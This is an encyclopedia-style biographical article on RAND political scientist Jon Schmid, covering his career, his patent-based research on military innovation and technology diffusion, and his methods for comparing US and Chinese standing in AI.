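# Jon Schmid, political scientist of innovation at RAND

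## Training, career and current role

Jon Schmid is a political scientist at RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its defence work for the US government. He studies why some countries produce more new technology than others, how military technology spreads between countries, and how an outsider can tell which country is ahead in a field such as artificial intelligence. He came to these subjects from economics and finance, after several years consulting on economic development. He has worked at RAND since 2018 and also teaches at Carnegie Mellon University.

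### What RAND is

RAND is a nonprofit that calls itself nonpartisan. Most of Schmid's defence reports come from its National Security Research Division, which RAND says helps the Department of War (the current administration's name for the Department of Defense) and other national security bodies. The division includes the National Defense Research Institute, a "federally funded research and development center", which means that a private organisation runs it with long-term government funding. The institute's sponsors include the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Staff, the Navy, the Marine Corps and the defence intelligence agencies.

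*Assessing Systemic Strengths and Vulnerabilities of China's Defense Industrial Base* (Weinbaum, O'Connell and colleagues, 2022), which Schmid co-wrote, describes how one such commission ran. Congress required the study in the defence authorisation act for 2021, and a Pentagon office that reviews foreign investment sponsored it. The team finished the research in October 2021, and the sponsor and the Pentagon's prepublication office then reviewed the text for security before RAND could release it. RAND also has its own quality checks and states that its publications do not necessarily reflect its sponsors' views, but the client usually chooses the research question.

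### Innovation, diffusion and the evidence of patents

The terms *innovation* and *diffusion* recur throughout Schmid's work. Innovation is the creation and first use of a new technology, and diffusion is its spread from its inventors to other organisations, uses or countries. For example, a firm innovates when it builds the first missile seeker of a new type, and the seeker diffuses when foreign armies buy or copy it.

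Nobody keeps a register of innovations or how they spread, so researchers look for indirect evidence, and patents are a good source. A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights for a limited time in exchange for publishing a description of the invention. Each patent has a date, an owner and a technical description, and researchers can count patents by country and by field. Citations give a rough measure of importance, because if many later patents or papers cite a patent, other people probably found it useful. Citations that cross a border can also show where knowledge went. For his own work on diffusion, Schmid built an original data set of patents held by organisations that serve the defence sector, according to Georgia Tech's *Schmid’s Article on Military Technology Diffusion Published in ‘Defence and Peace Economics’* (2017).

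Secrecy is another reason to use public records. Schmid's RAND colleague Parker, who works on quantum technology, told a US commission on China that the country's plans for putting quantum devices into military systems are much less clear than US plans (Parker, 2024). He argued that the science Chinese researchers publish still supports some tentative conclusions.

Weinbaum and colleagues found that in 2020 the United States published slightly more scientific papers than China, 597,385 against 566,914. But China led among the most-cited 0.1 percent of papers in the world, with 8,650 to the United States' 6,431. For military patents, accounting for quality instead narrowed China's lead. In 2019 Chinese organisations received 675 military patents and American organisations 220, a ratio of about three to one. After the team adjusted for quality, the figures were 544 and 369, or about one and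 a half to one. The adjustment treats the average American patent as worth about twice the average Chinese one, so the size of China's lead depends heavily on a judgement about quality.

The White House's *Strengthening the United States Defense Industrial Base* (2026), a chapter of an economic report, uses those adjusted figures as one sign that American and Chinese defence capacity are closer than spending totals suggest.

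Patent counts also miss some inventions. Firms may prefer to keep an invention as a trade secret, and governments classify some patents. Weinbaum and colleagues note that the US government was holding roughly 6,000 patents classified at the end of fiscal year 2020. That total built up over many years, but it is large compared with the 220 open military patents that American organisations received in 2019. The team answers that military patents do fit common definitions of military innovation, and refers readers to Schmid's dissertation. Their list of the top ten American military patent holders for 2019 gives some reason for caution, because it suggests that patent counts partly measure how willing organisations are to patent. Raytheon comes first, but Axon Enterprise, best known for Tasers and police body cameras, comes second, and Lockheed Martin, the world's largest arms maker, does not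 appear.

### From development consulting to a doctorate

Schmid received a BA in economics and international affairs from American University in 2003, according to his November 2021 CV. From December 2003 to December 2006 he worked for BG Consulting, an economic development firm. His assignments there included a plan to attract investment to Belize and a study of obstacles to Peruvian craft exports, both for the Inter-American Development Bank. He also worked on regulatory reform and privatisation in Bolivia for the World Bank, and on a USAID project on property rights for the poor.

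He finished an MS in finance at George Washington University in 2006, while still at the firm. His thesis was on the "volatility smile", a pattern in which options with a strike price far from the market price cost more than the standard pricing model predicts. He then worked at Columbia University, first as research coordinator in finance and economics from October 2007 to October 2008, and then as a research consultant at the Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory, the university's earth science institute, until March 2011.

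By the autumn of 2013, Schmid was a teaching assistant at Georgia Tech, where he earned his PhD at the Sam Nunn School of International Affairs in 2018. The degree is in "International Affairs, Science and Technology", not political science or public policy, although his job title is political scientist and several of his co-authors came from Georgia Tech's School of Public Policy. Its content was still close to political science, as he concentrated on international political economy, comparative politics and research methods. His dissertation is about what drives military innovation and how its products spread. According to Georgia Tech's summary, it starts from the premise that the capacity to make advanced weapons contributes to a state's standing in the global distribution of power.

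His interests seem to have shifted during the doctorate. In 2014 and 2015 he was research assistant to the economist Thomas Boston, with whom he wrote encyclopaedia entries on the poverty gap index and on cash and in-kind transfers. In 2015–2016 he held a Sam Nunn Security Fellowship, part of a MacArthur Foundation initiative on science, technology and security, and by 2016 he was giving conference papers on military alliances and lecturing on scientometrics, the statistical study of scientific publications. He was also a Presidential Fellow at Georgia Tech from 2014 to 2018, and the Nunn School twice named him its outstanding graduate student. He taught one course of his own there, American Government, in autumn 2017.

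Most of Schmid's academic articles have co-authors, many of them from Georgia Tech. He wrote about alliances and innovation with Mark Zachary Taylor and Matthew Brummer, and about the incentives facing Chinese innovators with Fei-Ling Wang. He studied the adoption of railways in China and Japan with Jonathan Huang, a postdoctoral researcher according to Georgia Tech's *Schmid and Huang Published in ‘International Studies Quarterly’* (2017). He wrote a case study of a university education venture abroad with Jan Youtie and Sergey Kolesnikov, both of the School of Public Policy according to Georgia Tech's *Ph.D Candidate John Schmid Publishes Article in Science and Public Policy*. He and Ayodeji Fajebe compared government, university and corporate patents, and he and Seokbeom Kwon tested whether collaboration on inventions differs between kinds of capitalism.

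A paper Schmid was writing with Michael C. Horowitz and Lucia Bird on the determinants of military innovation seems to have stalled. He listed it as in progress on a CV he wrote as a doctoral candidate, but the publications on his 2021 CV include no article by the three.

### Posts at RAND and Carnegie Mellon

Schmid joined RAND as an associate political scientist in April 2018 and became a full political scientist in July 2020. RAND gave him a medal award as a "key contributor" in 2019 and 2020. He became a senior political scientist some time between November 2021, the date of his CV, and 14 February 2025, when an opinion article in Military Times identified him by that title.

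Carnegie Mellon University's *Jon Schmid*, an undated profile, gives him the same title and also lists him as a lecturer at the Carnegie Mellon Institute for Strategy & Technology, the university's home for political science and international relations. He teaches course 84-110, "The Economics of Politics and Technology", there. The profile lists his current research topics as technology competition, defence innovation and the defence industrial base (the firms, laboratories and workers that supply a country's armed forces).

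### RAND reports to 2021

His first RAND reports were about unmanned vehicles. In 2019 he and six co-authors wrote a study for the Navy on current and future technology for unmanned maritime vehicles, which travel on or under the water. The following year he worked with Katharina Best and others on frameworks and tools for analysing the cyber threat from drones. He had also written a 2018 conference paper with Chad Ohlandt on how China develops and uses drones, and he later worked with Ohlandt again to propose a method for judging military technology competition.

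Two further reports deal with acquisition, or how the Pentagon develops and buys equipment. Jeffrey Drezner worked on both. One looks at how large, complex private companies use data and analytics, and draws implications for defence acquisition. The other, which Joel Predd led and RAND published in 2021, is about buying a "mosaic force", a military made of many smaller systems that commanders can recombine as needed, in place of a few large and expensive platforms. Buying such a force is difficult for a procurement system that developed around single big programmes, because the value of each system depends on the others.

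Also in 2021, Lauren Mayer, Schmid, Sydney Litterer and Marjory Blumenthal published a method for eliciting expert views on technological surprise. Structured elicitation means asking experts questions under a fixed procedure, so that their answers are comparable and no single confident expert decides the result. It suits this problem because past trends are of little help in predicting surprises. That year Schmid also published, as sole author, his method for measuring national standing in science and technology, with AI as the test case.

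### Defence industries and quantum technology

Since then, much of his RAND work has compared whole national systems. Weinbaum and colleagues assessed China's defence industrial base under six headings, from raw materials to the workforce. The part closest to Schmid's research covers the "national defence innovation system", meaning the organisations that take part in military innovation, the links between them and the institutions around them.

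By this account, China's output is high but the links are weak. In 2020 Chinese universities and firms wrote 1,946 scientific papers together, while their American counterparts wrote 8,162, although the two countries' total output was similar. The team also used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index to measure how concentrated research funding is. The index is the sum of the squares of each funder's share of funded publications, so a single funder would score 1 and a great many small ones would score near 0. China scored 0.55 and the United States 0.10, largely because one body, the National Natural Science Foundation of China, had a share of over 70 percent. These indicators are useful, but they capture only cooperation that ends in a published paper, so they miss informal contact such as a missile factory engineer telephoning a professor.

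A second theme of Schmid's work, mostly with Edward Parker and Daniel Gonzales, is quantum technology, which uses the physics of very small systems for computing, communication and sensing. In RAND's *An Assessment of the U.S. and Chinese Industrial Bases in Quantum Technology*, Parker, Gonzales and colleagues proposed metrics for research, government support, private industry and technical achievement. They applied all the metrics to the United States but only most of them to China, so the two assessments are not fully comparable. A 2023 companion study by Parker, Silberglitt and colleagues, *An Assessment of U.S.-Allied Nations' Industrial Bases in Quantum Technology*, covers Australia, the UK, Germany and Japan and recommends ways for the United States to keep strong research ties with its allies.

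Gonzales and Schmid worked together again on a method for comparing American and Chinese progress in military technology, which Congress had asked for in the defence authorisation act for 2022. Harting, Gonzales and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Analysis of U.S. and PRC Efforts to Advance Critical Military Technology*, designed it for directed energy, hypersonics, biotechnology, quantum science and cyberspace. Analysts first define the technology and its current state, then measure 15 elements of each country's research and development. Next they assess whether the technology would help with a specific military task and what the other side could do to counter it, neither of which patent counts can show. Finally, they describe the uncertainties and make recommendations.

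### A public position on weapons buying

Schmid has also argued for policy under his own name. In *What the Pentagon might learn from Ukraine about fielding new tech* (Military Times, 2025), he and the RAND defence analyst Erik E. Mueller urge the Pentagon to consider using commercial technology more aggressively. They write that a state-owned enterprise dominated Ukraine's slow and opaque procurement system before the war, but that after the invasion Ukraine bought commercial drones and armed them. In one case, Ukrainians fitted tail fins to Soviet-era anti-tank grenades, which soldiers previously had to throw from close range, and dropped them from domestically developed drones.

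Their second lesson comes from Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that uses an online platform to connect soldiers with developers who might build what they need. It had made more than 400 grants worth about $19 million, an average of under $50,000 each. Schmid and Mueller acknowledge that Ukraine's methods will not transfer exactly, and that its experience cannot show which of the many American reform proposals would work best. They conclude that the reasoning behind those proposals is sound. The evidence for that is thinner than in Schmid's research reports, because it consists of examples from one country fighting for survival, with no comparison to what the same money would have bought through the older process.

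## Academic research on why countries innovate and how military technology spreads

Economists usually explain a country's inventiveness by domestic conditions such as its patent laws, universities and research budget. Schmid's academic work adds politics as an explanation, especially international politics.

### The dissertation: threat and capacity

In his dissertation, "On the Determinants of Military Technology Innovation and Diffusion", Schmid uses what he calls threat-capacity theory to explain why some states produce more new military technology than others. According to the theory, a state's output of military technology depends mainly on how threatened it is and on its "innovative infrastructure", roughly its general ability to invent. The intuition is that a threatened state cannot invent much without engineers, while a rich, safe state has little reason to invent weapons.

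To test the theory, Schmid compared the number of military patents that a large group of states produced over a long period. His measures of threat and capacity explained much of the variation between countries and over time, according to Georgia Tech's *Congratulations to Jon Schmid for Successfully Defending his Dissertation*. This is a correlation, and the cause could also run the other way, since a state that builds new weapons may alarm its neighbours and create the threat. While still a doctoral candidate, Schmid had a paper under review on whether external threats drive military innovation, and its title included the phrase "empirical evidence in the affirmative". His 2021 CV lists no article with that title.

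Another chapter examines the rapid change in the American intelligence services after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957. Schmid applied a model by the political scientist Barry Posen, in which military organisations seldom reform themselves and outsiders force them to change when a foreign danger grows. He concluded that the model fits. Alarm about the Soviet Union led outsiders to audit the agencies, and this seems to have started the improvement in how they gathered and analysed information on Soviet rockets and missiles. The case makes the mechanism believable, but a single success cannot show how often threats fail to produce reform.

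Schmid also offered preliminary evidence that inventors developed countermeasures to improvised explosive devices in response to deaths from those devices. This may be a sharper test than national totals because it links one threat to one kind of technology. He acknowledged that the dissertation leaves out how technology interacts with doctrine, the way armed forces plan to fight.

### Alliances

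Schmid, Brummer and Taylor (2017) write in *Innovation and Alliances* that nobody has found a set of domestic institutions or policies that explains why national innovation rates differ. They argue that the missing factor is international security. In their data, countries with a military alliance with the United States innovate more across the whole economy, and this result holds across different periods and versions of the statistical model.

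Schmid and colleagues found no such benefit in military technology, and suggest that an alliance may substitute for being at the frontier of that technology. Presumably a country that can count on American protection has less need to invent its own missiles, and its engineers can do other work.

Matthew Brummer took the question further in his University of Tokyo doctoral thesis, *International Relations and National Innovation* (2020). In a chapter with the same title as the joint article, he measures security ties by joint military exercises, official military visits and alliance with the United States, and innovation by a weighted count of patents per head. He reaches the same result on alliances as the article. He also finds that threats raise both general and military innovation, which agrees with Schmid's dissertation.

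Brummer's third conclusion, that threats, alliances and innovation all determine one another, complicates the first two. If he is right, part of the link between American alliances and innovation may exist because technologically strong countries make attractive allies. Signing a treaty might then increase a country's innovation by less than the link suggests.

### Incentives in China and railways in East Asia

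Schmid's 2017 article with Fei-Ling Wang, "Beyond National Innovation Systems: Incentives and China's Innovation Performance", focuses on what a state rewards at home rather than on relations between states. Research on national innovation systems describes a country's innovating organisations and the links between them, whereas Schmid and Wang emphasise incentives. An earlier version of their title also mentioned politics and culture.

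Long and Wang (2014), in *China's Patent Explosion and Its Quality Implications*, studied Chinese patents from 1985 to 2010 and found that their innovative content had not grown in proportion to their number. They attribute much of this to policies that promote patenting, which increased applications but lowered average quality. The pattern was especially clear among firms, the policies' main target. Long and Wang judged quality by how often applicants withdrew applications and how often owners renewed patents. Renewal is a sensible test because few owners keep paying fees on a patent that is worth nothing to them.

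Nan Jia, Kenneth Huang and Cyndi Zhang later found something similar in certain state-owned Chinese firms. Policy meant to encourage innovation sharply increased the number of patents these firms had but made their patents less novel, according to a press release from PR Newswire (2020). Both studies suggest that rewarding patents increases their number, and that an analyst who simply counts them will overestimate the country's progress.

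"State Adoption of Transformative Technology", a 2017 article written with Jonathan Huang, compares early railways in China under the late Qing dynasty with those in Japan under the Meiji government. Japan opened its first line in 1872, while Qing officials bought a British-built line near Shanghai in 1877 and tore it up. The railway had already been invented elsewhere, so a difference in inventiveness cannot explain the gap, and the article's title names the state as the adopter. Comparing two countries allows close study of such decisions, but China and Japan also differed in size, finances and much else, and two cases cannot separate the effects of all these differences.

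"Collaboration in innovation: An empirical test of Varieties of Capitalism" (2020), which Schmid wrote with Seokbeom Kwon, tests a theory about domestic institutions. The theory divides rich economies into those where firms deal with each other mainly through competitive markets, as in the United States, and those where they rely more on lasting ties with banks, unions and other firms, as in Germany. Data on collaboration are well suited to testing it because firms used to lasting ties might also be expected to invent together more often.

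Closer to his earlier consulting career is an article that Schmid wrote with Rahul Pathak on collaboration in development work in Nigeria and Ghana.

### Does military technology spread less than civilian technology?

The United States spent $73.5 billion on defence research and development in 2015, more than half of all federal research and development spending. The benefit to the wider economy depends partly on whether the resulting technology spreads beyond the arms industry. In *The Diffusion of Military Technology*, Schmid (2017) tested the prevailing view that it mostly does not.

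John Alic and four co-authors had set out that view in the book *Beyond Spinoff* (1992). They described military and commercial innovation as two largely separate systems. A commercial firm hears constantly from its customers and may replace a product within a few years, while an arms maker follows a government's written requirements and its product cycle can last decades. Secrecy rules and export controls keep knowledge inside the military system, and burdensome accounting rules discourage new firms from entering it. Scholars therefore expected military technology to spread less than comparable civilian technology. Almost all their evidence came from case studies, and the economist David Mowery had called for research using patents.

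Schmid began with the 50 organisations that held the most military patents. He dropped those whose patents were less than 5 percent military, such as Samsung and IBM, and kept 35, including Boeing, Raytheon, Thales and the US Navy. His data cover 17,735 of their inventions from 2006 to 2010, of which 2,112 were military. He identified the military inventions using categories that specialists at Thomson Reuters assign by hand, because the standard international class for weapons also includes non-military inventions, such as an electronic dart game by Sega.

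His measure of diffusion is the number of later patents that cite an invention. The average was 2.3, but 43 percent of the inventions had no citations at all and one had 200. He therefore used negative binomial regression, which suits counts that vary this much. In simplified form the model is:

log(expected citations) = a + b × military + controls

The variable "military" is 1 for a military patent and 0 for a civilian one. The controls are how many technical categories the patent covers, how many earlier works it cites, how many jurisdictions the owner filed it in, and the year.

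Schmid estimated b at −0.03, meaning that a military patent received about 3 percent fewer citations, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error runs from roughly 11 percent fewer to 6 percent more, so a large disadvantage for military technology looks unlikely in these data. Without the American patents, which made up 57 percent of the sample, military patents had about 10 percent fewer citations, with a margin from 21 percent fewer to 2 percent more. This is still not a significant difference by the usual standard, but a real gap outside the United States remains possible.

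Schmid noticed this too, and thought it supported an earlier suggestion that the United States links its defence and civilian sectors better than most countries do. But in *Patents and Dual-use Technology*, Acosta, Coronado and colleagues (2018) found that among the largest defence companies, European firms were more involved, per employee, in technology with both military and civilian uses than American firms were.

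Schmid found no significant difference in diffusion between military inventions owned by firms and those owned by government agencies. Scholars had expected firms' inventions to diffuse more because firms have a reason to sell them, but there was also reason to expect the opposite, since a firm may refuse to license a patent to its competitors. Only 421 of the military patents belonged to a single government agency, and the margin of error is wide, from about 23 percent fewer citations to 16 percent more. The evidence of equality is therefore weaker here than in the comparison between military and civilian patents.

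An organisation's experience, measured by its total number of patents, predicted greater diffusion. Each additional thousand patents went with about 14 percent more citations for its military inventions. Among American patents alone, however, the relationship reversed. Strong patent protection went with greater diffusion only when American patents were included, probably because the United States had the highest protection score of any country and its patents collect more citations than most. When Schmid removed them, one version of the model linked stronger protection to significantly less diffusion.

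The main finding contradicts the older view less directly than it first appears to, because Schmid counted every later citation, including those from other military patents and from the same company. He did this on purpose, arguing that knowledge passed between military projects also strengthens the firms involved. A missile patent cited only by later missile patents therefore counts as having diffused, whereas Alic and his co-authors were mostly worried about whether knowledge reaches civilian industry.

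By comparing Boeing's military patents with its civilian ones, Schmid avoided confusing a difference between technologies with a difference between companies. But if the habits and rules of defence work isolate the whole company, they would hold back both sets of patents, and the comparison would not reveal the effect.

The gaps that secrecy leaves in patent data matter more here than in a simple count, because secrecy is itself one of the barriers cited in the older view. The data exclude the inventions for which that barrier is highest, so the finding is best read as applying to military technology that its owners were willing to publish.

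Schmid warned against concluding that military research is good value for the wider economy. He had no data on what each invention cost, and thought military and civilian patents probably differ in cost.

### Why the barriers might not show

Schmid accepted that the barriers exist and looked for something that might offset them. He borrowed an idea from the economist Vernon Ruttan, who argued that military funding is unusually effective at producing general-purpose technologies, which are used across the whole economy, such as computers, semiconductors and the internet. No single firm can capture enough of the gains from such a technology to justify decades of investment, but an army can wait that long for results. If some military inventions are of this type, their wide use could make up for the poor diffusion of the rest.

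Schmid tests part of this idea in the dissertation's next chapter, and his 2019 article with Ayodeji Fajebe addresses the same question. In the chapter, he compares patents from firms, universities and government research agencies by how often later patents cite them and by how general they are, which usually means how many different technical fields those later patents come from. According to Georgia Tech, university patents were cited more than corporate ones, and both university and government patents were more general than corporate patents.

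This supports Ruttan's argument only weakly. About four in five of the military patents in the diffusion study did not belong to a single government agency, and most of the 35 organisations were companies, the type of owner whose patents Schmid found to be least general. The explanation works only if military patents held by companies are more general than other corporate patents, which a comparison between types of owner cannot establish.

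After joining RAND, Schmid returned to the role of different organisations in *Technological Emergence and Military Technology Innovation* (2023). He used an algorithm to search roughly 300,000 technical terms from military patents granted between 1980 and 2019 for those whose use grew suddenly and fast. He treats such a surge as a sign that a new technology is emerging. Emergence was high from 1996 to 2008, when many types of organisation were contributing, and has been markedly lower in recent years.

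In the period of low emergence, companies from outside the traditional defence industry, individual inventors and large defence contractors all contributed less to the patents containing these fast-growing terms. Schmid concludes that governments should seek a mix of organisation types in defence innovation, and might do better with separate measures for each type than with a single policy. The pattern fits that advice but does not prove it, because a burst of new technology could itself draw newcomers into the field.

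## Measuring which country leads in AI and military technology

The Department of Defense asked RAND for a quick way to compare the United States with other countries in a given field of science or technology, using only public information. Schmid's *An Open-Source Method for Assessing National Scientific and Technological Standing* (2021) proposed four measures that an analyst can calculate from databases of papers and patents, and tested them on artificial intelligence and machine learning.

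### The four measures

The first measure is high-impact publications, the number of a country's papers that fall in the top tenth of their field by citations. An AI paper from 2015 needed more than 18 citations to qualify. Germany published 1,060 AI papers that year, and its score was 210, the number that passed that threshold. Schmid leaves out the other 850 because the average quality of papers differs between countries. He and Fei-Ling Wang had found that cash incentives to publish seem to have produced a glut of weak papers in China.

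Network density shows how much researchers collaborate. When people from two organisations write a paper together, they create a tie between those organisations, and density is the number of ties divided by the number of possible ties:

density = ties ÷ [n(n − 1)/2]

Here n is the number of organisations, so ten organisations could have at most 45 ties. Schmid includes this measure because earlier studies found that teams produce more highly cited research than people working alone.

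For patents, he adjusts the count by family size, the number of countries in which the owner has filed for the same invention:

quality-adjusted patents = patents × (country's average family size ÷ global average family size)

Filing abroad costs money, so inventors are less likely to do it for a weak patent. The adjustment raises the American count and lowers the Chinese one, which fits Schmid and Wang's finding that other patents cite American patents 2.25 times as often as Chinese ones. But owners also file where they hope to sell, so a Chinese firm with a huge home market may not patent a good invention abroad.

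The last measure, organisational capacity, is the number of organisations that published in the field plus the number that patented in it. An organisation that did both counts twice.

An analyst can apply all four measures to a new field by changing the search terms. Many other indexes are harder to transfer. For example, the Global AI Index, by the British company Tortoise Media, counted downloads of software packages for the programming language Python. Those downloads are a sensible sign of AI talent but would be useless for assessing talent in nuclear power.

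### The AI results for 2017–2018

Schmid used 40,988 articles and 48,981 patents from 2017 and 2018 to compare nine countries that his sponsor had chosen. The United States came first on three measures and China on one.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact publications | 2,005 | 1,033 |
| Network density | 0.027% | 0.017% |
| Patents before adjustment | 3,442 | 18,646 |
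| Quality-adjusted patents | 5,091 | 14,875 |
| Organisational capacity | 5,543 | 4,726 |

Adjusting for quality reduced China's lead in patents from 5.4:1 to 2.9:1. Schmid concluded that there was a strong case for calling the United States the global leader in AI. The data predate ChatGPT by about four years, so the result doesn't establish which country leads now.

He also used the data to study patents that combine AI with cybersecurity. The United States led early on, but Chinese patenting accelerated from 2015, and by 2017 the two countries were roughly level after the quality adjustment. Between 2010 and 2019, American patents mentioned malware more often (66 to 13), while Chinese patents mentioned intrusion detection more often (86 to 24). Schmid warns that some of these gaps may only reflect which words patent writers in each country prefer.

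### Checking the figures

The density result is weaker than it looks because it ranks countries only by their number of ties, and countries with more researchers will tend to have more ties. Schmid's report divides each country's ties by the same number of possible ties, which a note gives as 631,492,491 among 35,539 organisations. The stated densities are consistent with this. The United States had 173,624 ties and China 108,316, and dividing each number by the country's density gives about 640 million possible ties in both cases.

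Dividing by the possible ties among each country's own publishing organisations would give about 1.2 percent for the United States and 2.2 percent for China, which reverses the order. This is only a rough check, because the ties seem to include foreign partners. A few very large projects may also distort the totals, since a single paper with authors from 300 organisations would create 44,850 ties. Russia had 86,460 ties from 688 articles, or 126 per article, compared with 13 for the United States.

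The American lead in high-impact publications also came from volume. About 15.4 percent of American articles and 15.7 percent of Chinese ones were high-impact, but the United States published roughly twice as many articles. Its lead in organisational capacity also rests on publishing, since China had 1,584 patenting organisations and the United States only 241. Volume is a real strength, but because all three American first places depend on publishing, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Schmid cautions that his measures are not independent.

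Schmid's final table also ranks Germany fifth, but his chart of high-impact publications gives it 191, which would put it seventh, behind Japan with 217 and France with 192. The chart labels Germany's 191 as 8 percent of the total and India's 372 as 4 percent, so someone may have swapped either the percentages or the counts. Germany would still be seventh if the percentages were swapped and would be fourth if the counts were, so neither mistake explains fifth place. The top three countries stay the same either way, but the middle of the ranking is unreliable.

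The patent figures also have problems. Schmid describes China's 18,646 patents as 49.7 percent of the global total, but they are 38 percent of the 48,981 in his data set. He ends his chart of cybersecurity patents at 2017 because the database was incomplete for 2018, yet his main patent results include 2018. China's lead is too large for either problem to overturn.

A more serious concern is that he searched for articles using only "machine learning" and "artificial intelligence", whereas his patent search used dozens of technical terms, such as "deep learning" and "neural network", as well as patent classification codes. The article search would have missed a paper on neural networks that contained neither phrase. The sample may therefore favour papers that apply AI or discuss it in general over technical work on its methods.

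### Why Schmid gives no overall score

Many indexes weight their measures and add them into a single score, called a composite indicator. Schmid does not use one, for two reasons. First, a composite hides differences that matter for policy. A country with excellent papers but few patents might get a middling score, and readers would not see that it was failing to turn its science into products. Second, studies of innovation indexes have found that rankings can change considerably with the choice of weights.

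His own results illustrate the second point. If an analyst scores each country as a fraction of the best result on each measure and weights the four measures equally, the United States gets 0.84 and China 0.75. But if patents get slightly more than a third of the weight and the other measures share the rest equally, China comes first. If the analyst combines the two countries' ranks instead of their results, China comes first only when patents get more than two-thirds of the weight.

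Some indexes are less fragile. Schmid notes that the Global AI Index tested its weights and found its rankings very stable. Refusing to combine the measures also has a drawback, because an official deciding where to spend money will still weigh them somehow, and without a formula nobody else can check how. Schmid accepts that he sometimes cannot name an overall leader using his method, and he prefers a long-winded conclusion to a misleading one.

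He also says the method would work badly for nuclear technology, because countries keep much of that research secret, and for fields that need expensive test facilities, where papers and patents leave out too much. For hypersonic weapons, he suggests also counting wind tunnels. The method covers only technology that a country develops itself, not what it buys, steals or receives from another government. This is a large omission for military technology, since atomic weapons and rockets both spread between countries after the Second World War.

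### How the United States and China compare in 2026

China now leads on several measures similar to Schmid's. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Chinese publications received 20.6 percent of all citations to AI research in 2024, and American ones received 12.6 percent. China's share of the 100 most-cited AI papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024. China also leads in patent grants, although American patents have more impact. These figures are not directly comparable with Schmid's because they come from a different database and 39.3 percent of the 2024 publications could not be assigned to any country. Still, China would probably do much better on his first measure today.

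Papers and patents have also become a poorer guide to who has the best AI. Companies produced more than 90 percent of notable AI models in 2025, and the developers of the most capable models publish the least about how they made them. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models from the United States that year and 30 from China. In March 2026, the best American model was 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

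Opinions have since differed on whether the gap will last. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called it "narrow and fragile" in an Associated Press article by Chan and Castillo (2026), *As the world debates the risks of AI, China closes the technology gap*. In late November, Ahmed (2026) raised the possibility of a gap of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. He pointed to export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one.

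The answer also depends on what one counts. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) compares three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones, which suggests that China has more depth even if it lacks the best model. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that the United States would have the decisive advantage if only computing power and the race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can, mattered. The United States is ahead in the most advanced AI, but a single score for "AI leadership" would hide most of these differences.

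Two newer American methods handle the problem differently. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does research for Congress, offers other analysts a framework for making their own comparisons. They first choose an outcome that policymakers care about, such as influence over global AI standards. Then they pick indicators under four headings (science and technology, human capital, governance, and the economy), analyse the data and develop policy options.

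The framework separates "drivers", which help cause an outcome, from "signals", which show progress towards it. Research spending can be a driver of AI development, while papers and patents are signals. By this definition Schmid's measures are mostly signals, so they can show that a country is behind but not what it should change. GAO allows composite scores, but tells analysts to test how much the results depend on their choices and to break each score into its parts. This partly answers Schmid's objections, provided that readers look at the parts as well as the overall score.

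The Tech Scorecard from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, compares the United States and China in five categories: innovation, industrial capacity, markets, talent and government policy. Experts choose measures suited to the technology, rate their importance as high, medium or low, and score both countries from 1 to 5. Weighted averages determine which country leads in each category. SCSP gives no overall number, because that would require assumptions about how much each category matters. This makes its approach closer to Schmid's than its use of weights suggests.

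In SCSP's *The Tech Scorecard Methodology*, experts give one of three verdicts: "US lead", "contested" or "China lead". The scorecard can include factories and supply chains, which Schmid's four measures leave out, but it relies much more on judgement. Two analysts using Schmid's method with the same search terms should get the same numbers, whereas two panels of SCSP experts might reach different verdicts.

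### Net technical assessment

In *Net Technical Assessment*, Schmid, Ohlandt and Cochran (2024) propose a method for assessing both which country leads in a technology and whether that technology matters in a war, which the Pentagon could not learn from even a perfect ranking. They describe a naive approach, in which an analyst measures how advanced each country's technology is and names the most advanced the leader, and argue that it is necessary but not enough.

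Their reasoning comes from Andrew Marshall, who developed "net assessment" at RAND and then at the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which he founded in 1973 and led until 2015. Marshall thought that military power depends on the situation. Comparing one side's missiles with the other's is misleading, because each side's missiles have to get past the other's missile defences. He complained that the United States tended to respond to enemy bombers by building more bombers when it could have improved its air defences. Because power depends on the situation, it does not always give a consistent ranking. Country A may be stronger than B, and B stronger than C, without A being stronger than C.

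Marshall also rejected the idea that a government acts like one rational person. While studying Soviet weapons programmes in the 1950s, he came to think that analysts had to understand the bureaucracies and how their decisions built up over many years. He wanted assessments to describe the competition without recommending policy, because looking for a recommendation can distort the analysis.

Schmid and colleagues keep these principles but start with a technology that the Pentagon already considers important, whereas a traditional net assessment can move from a military problem to the technologies that might matter. They do this because predicting progress across all technologies would introduce too much error. Their method has three tasks.

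The first task is to establish the state of the art and where each country stands. Experts divide a broad field into three to twelve specific technologies that could be ready within 20 years and have high military impact. They judge how mature each one is and what is holding it back. The team then calculates Schmid's four measures for each technology and studies the relevant companies and government programmes. Experts also check the search terms. "Quantum", for example, is too broad for finding work on quantum key distribution, a way of sharing encryption keys.

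By this time the density measure had changed. A table on quantum communications gives the density within each country's own network, instead of using the common denominator of 2021. China comes first with 0.0020 and the United States second with 0.0014.

The second task is a one-day workshop on military uses, with engineers, military officers, strategists and regional specialists. The organisers present three scenarios: ordinary great-power competition, "grey-zone" pressure on an American partner that stops short of war, and major combat. They choose the scenarios for their importance to American strategy, largely without regard to whether the technology would be useful in them. This reduces the risk of designing scenarios to suit the technology.

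Participants then suggest specific uses for the technology and score each from 0 to 5 on the military advantage it would bring (from none to revolutionary) and on how soon it could be in service (from never to within two years). Where scores differ widely, participants explain their votes and the group votes again, which shows where the experts still disagree. The fixed procedure resembles the one in Schmid's work on technological surprise.

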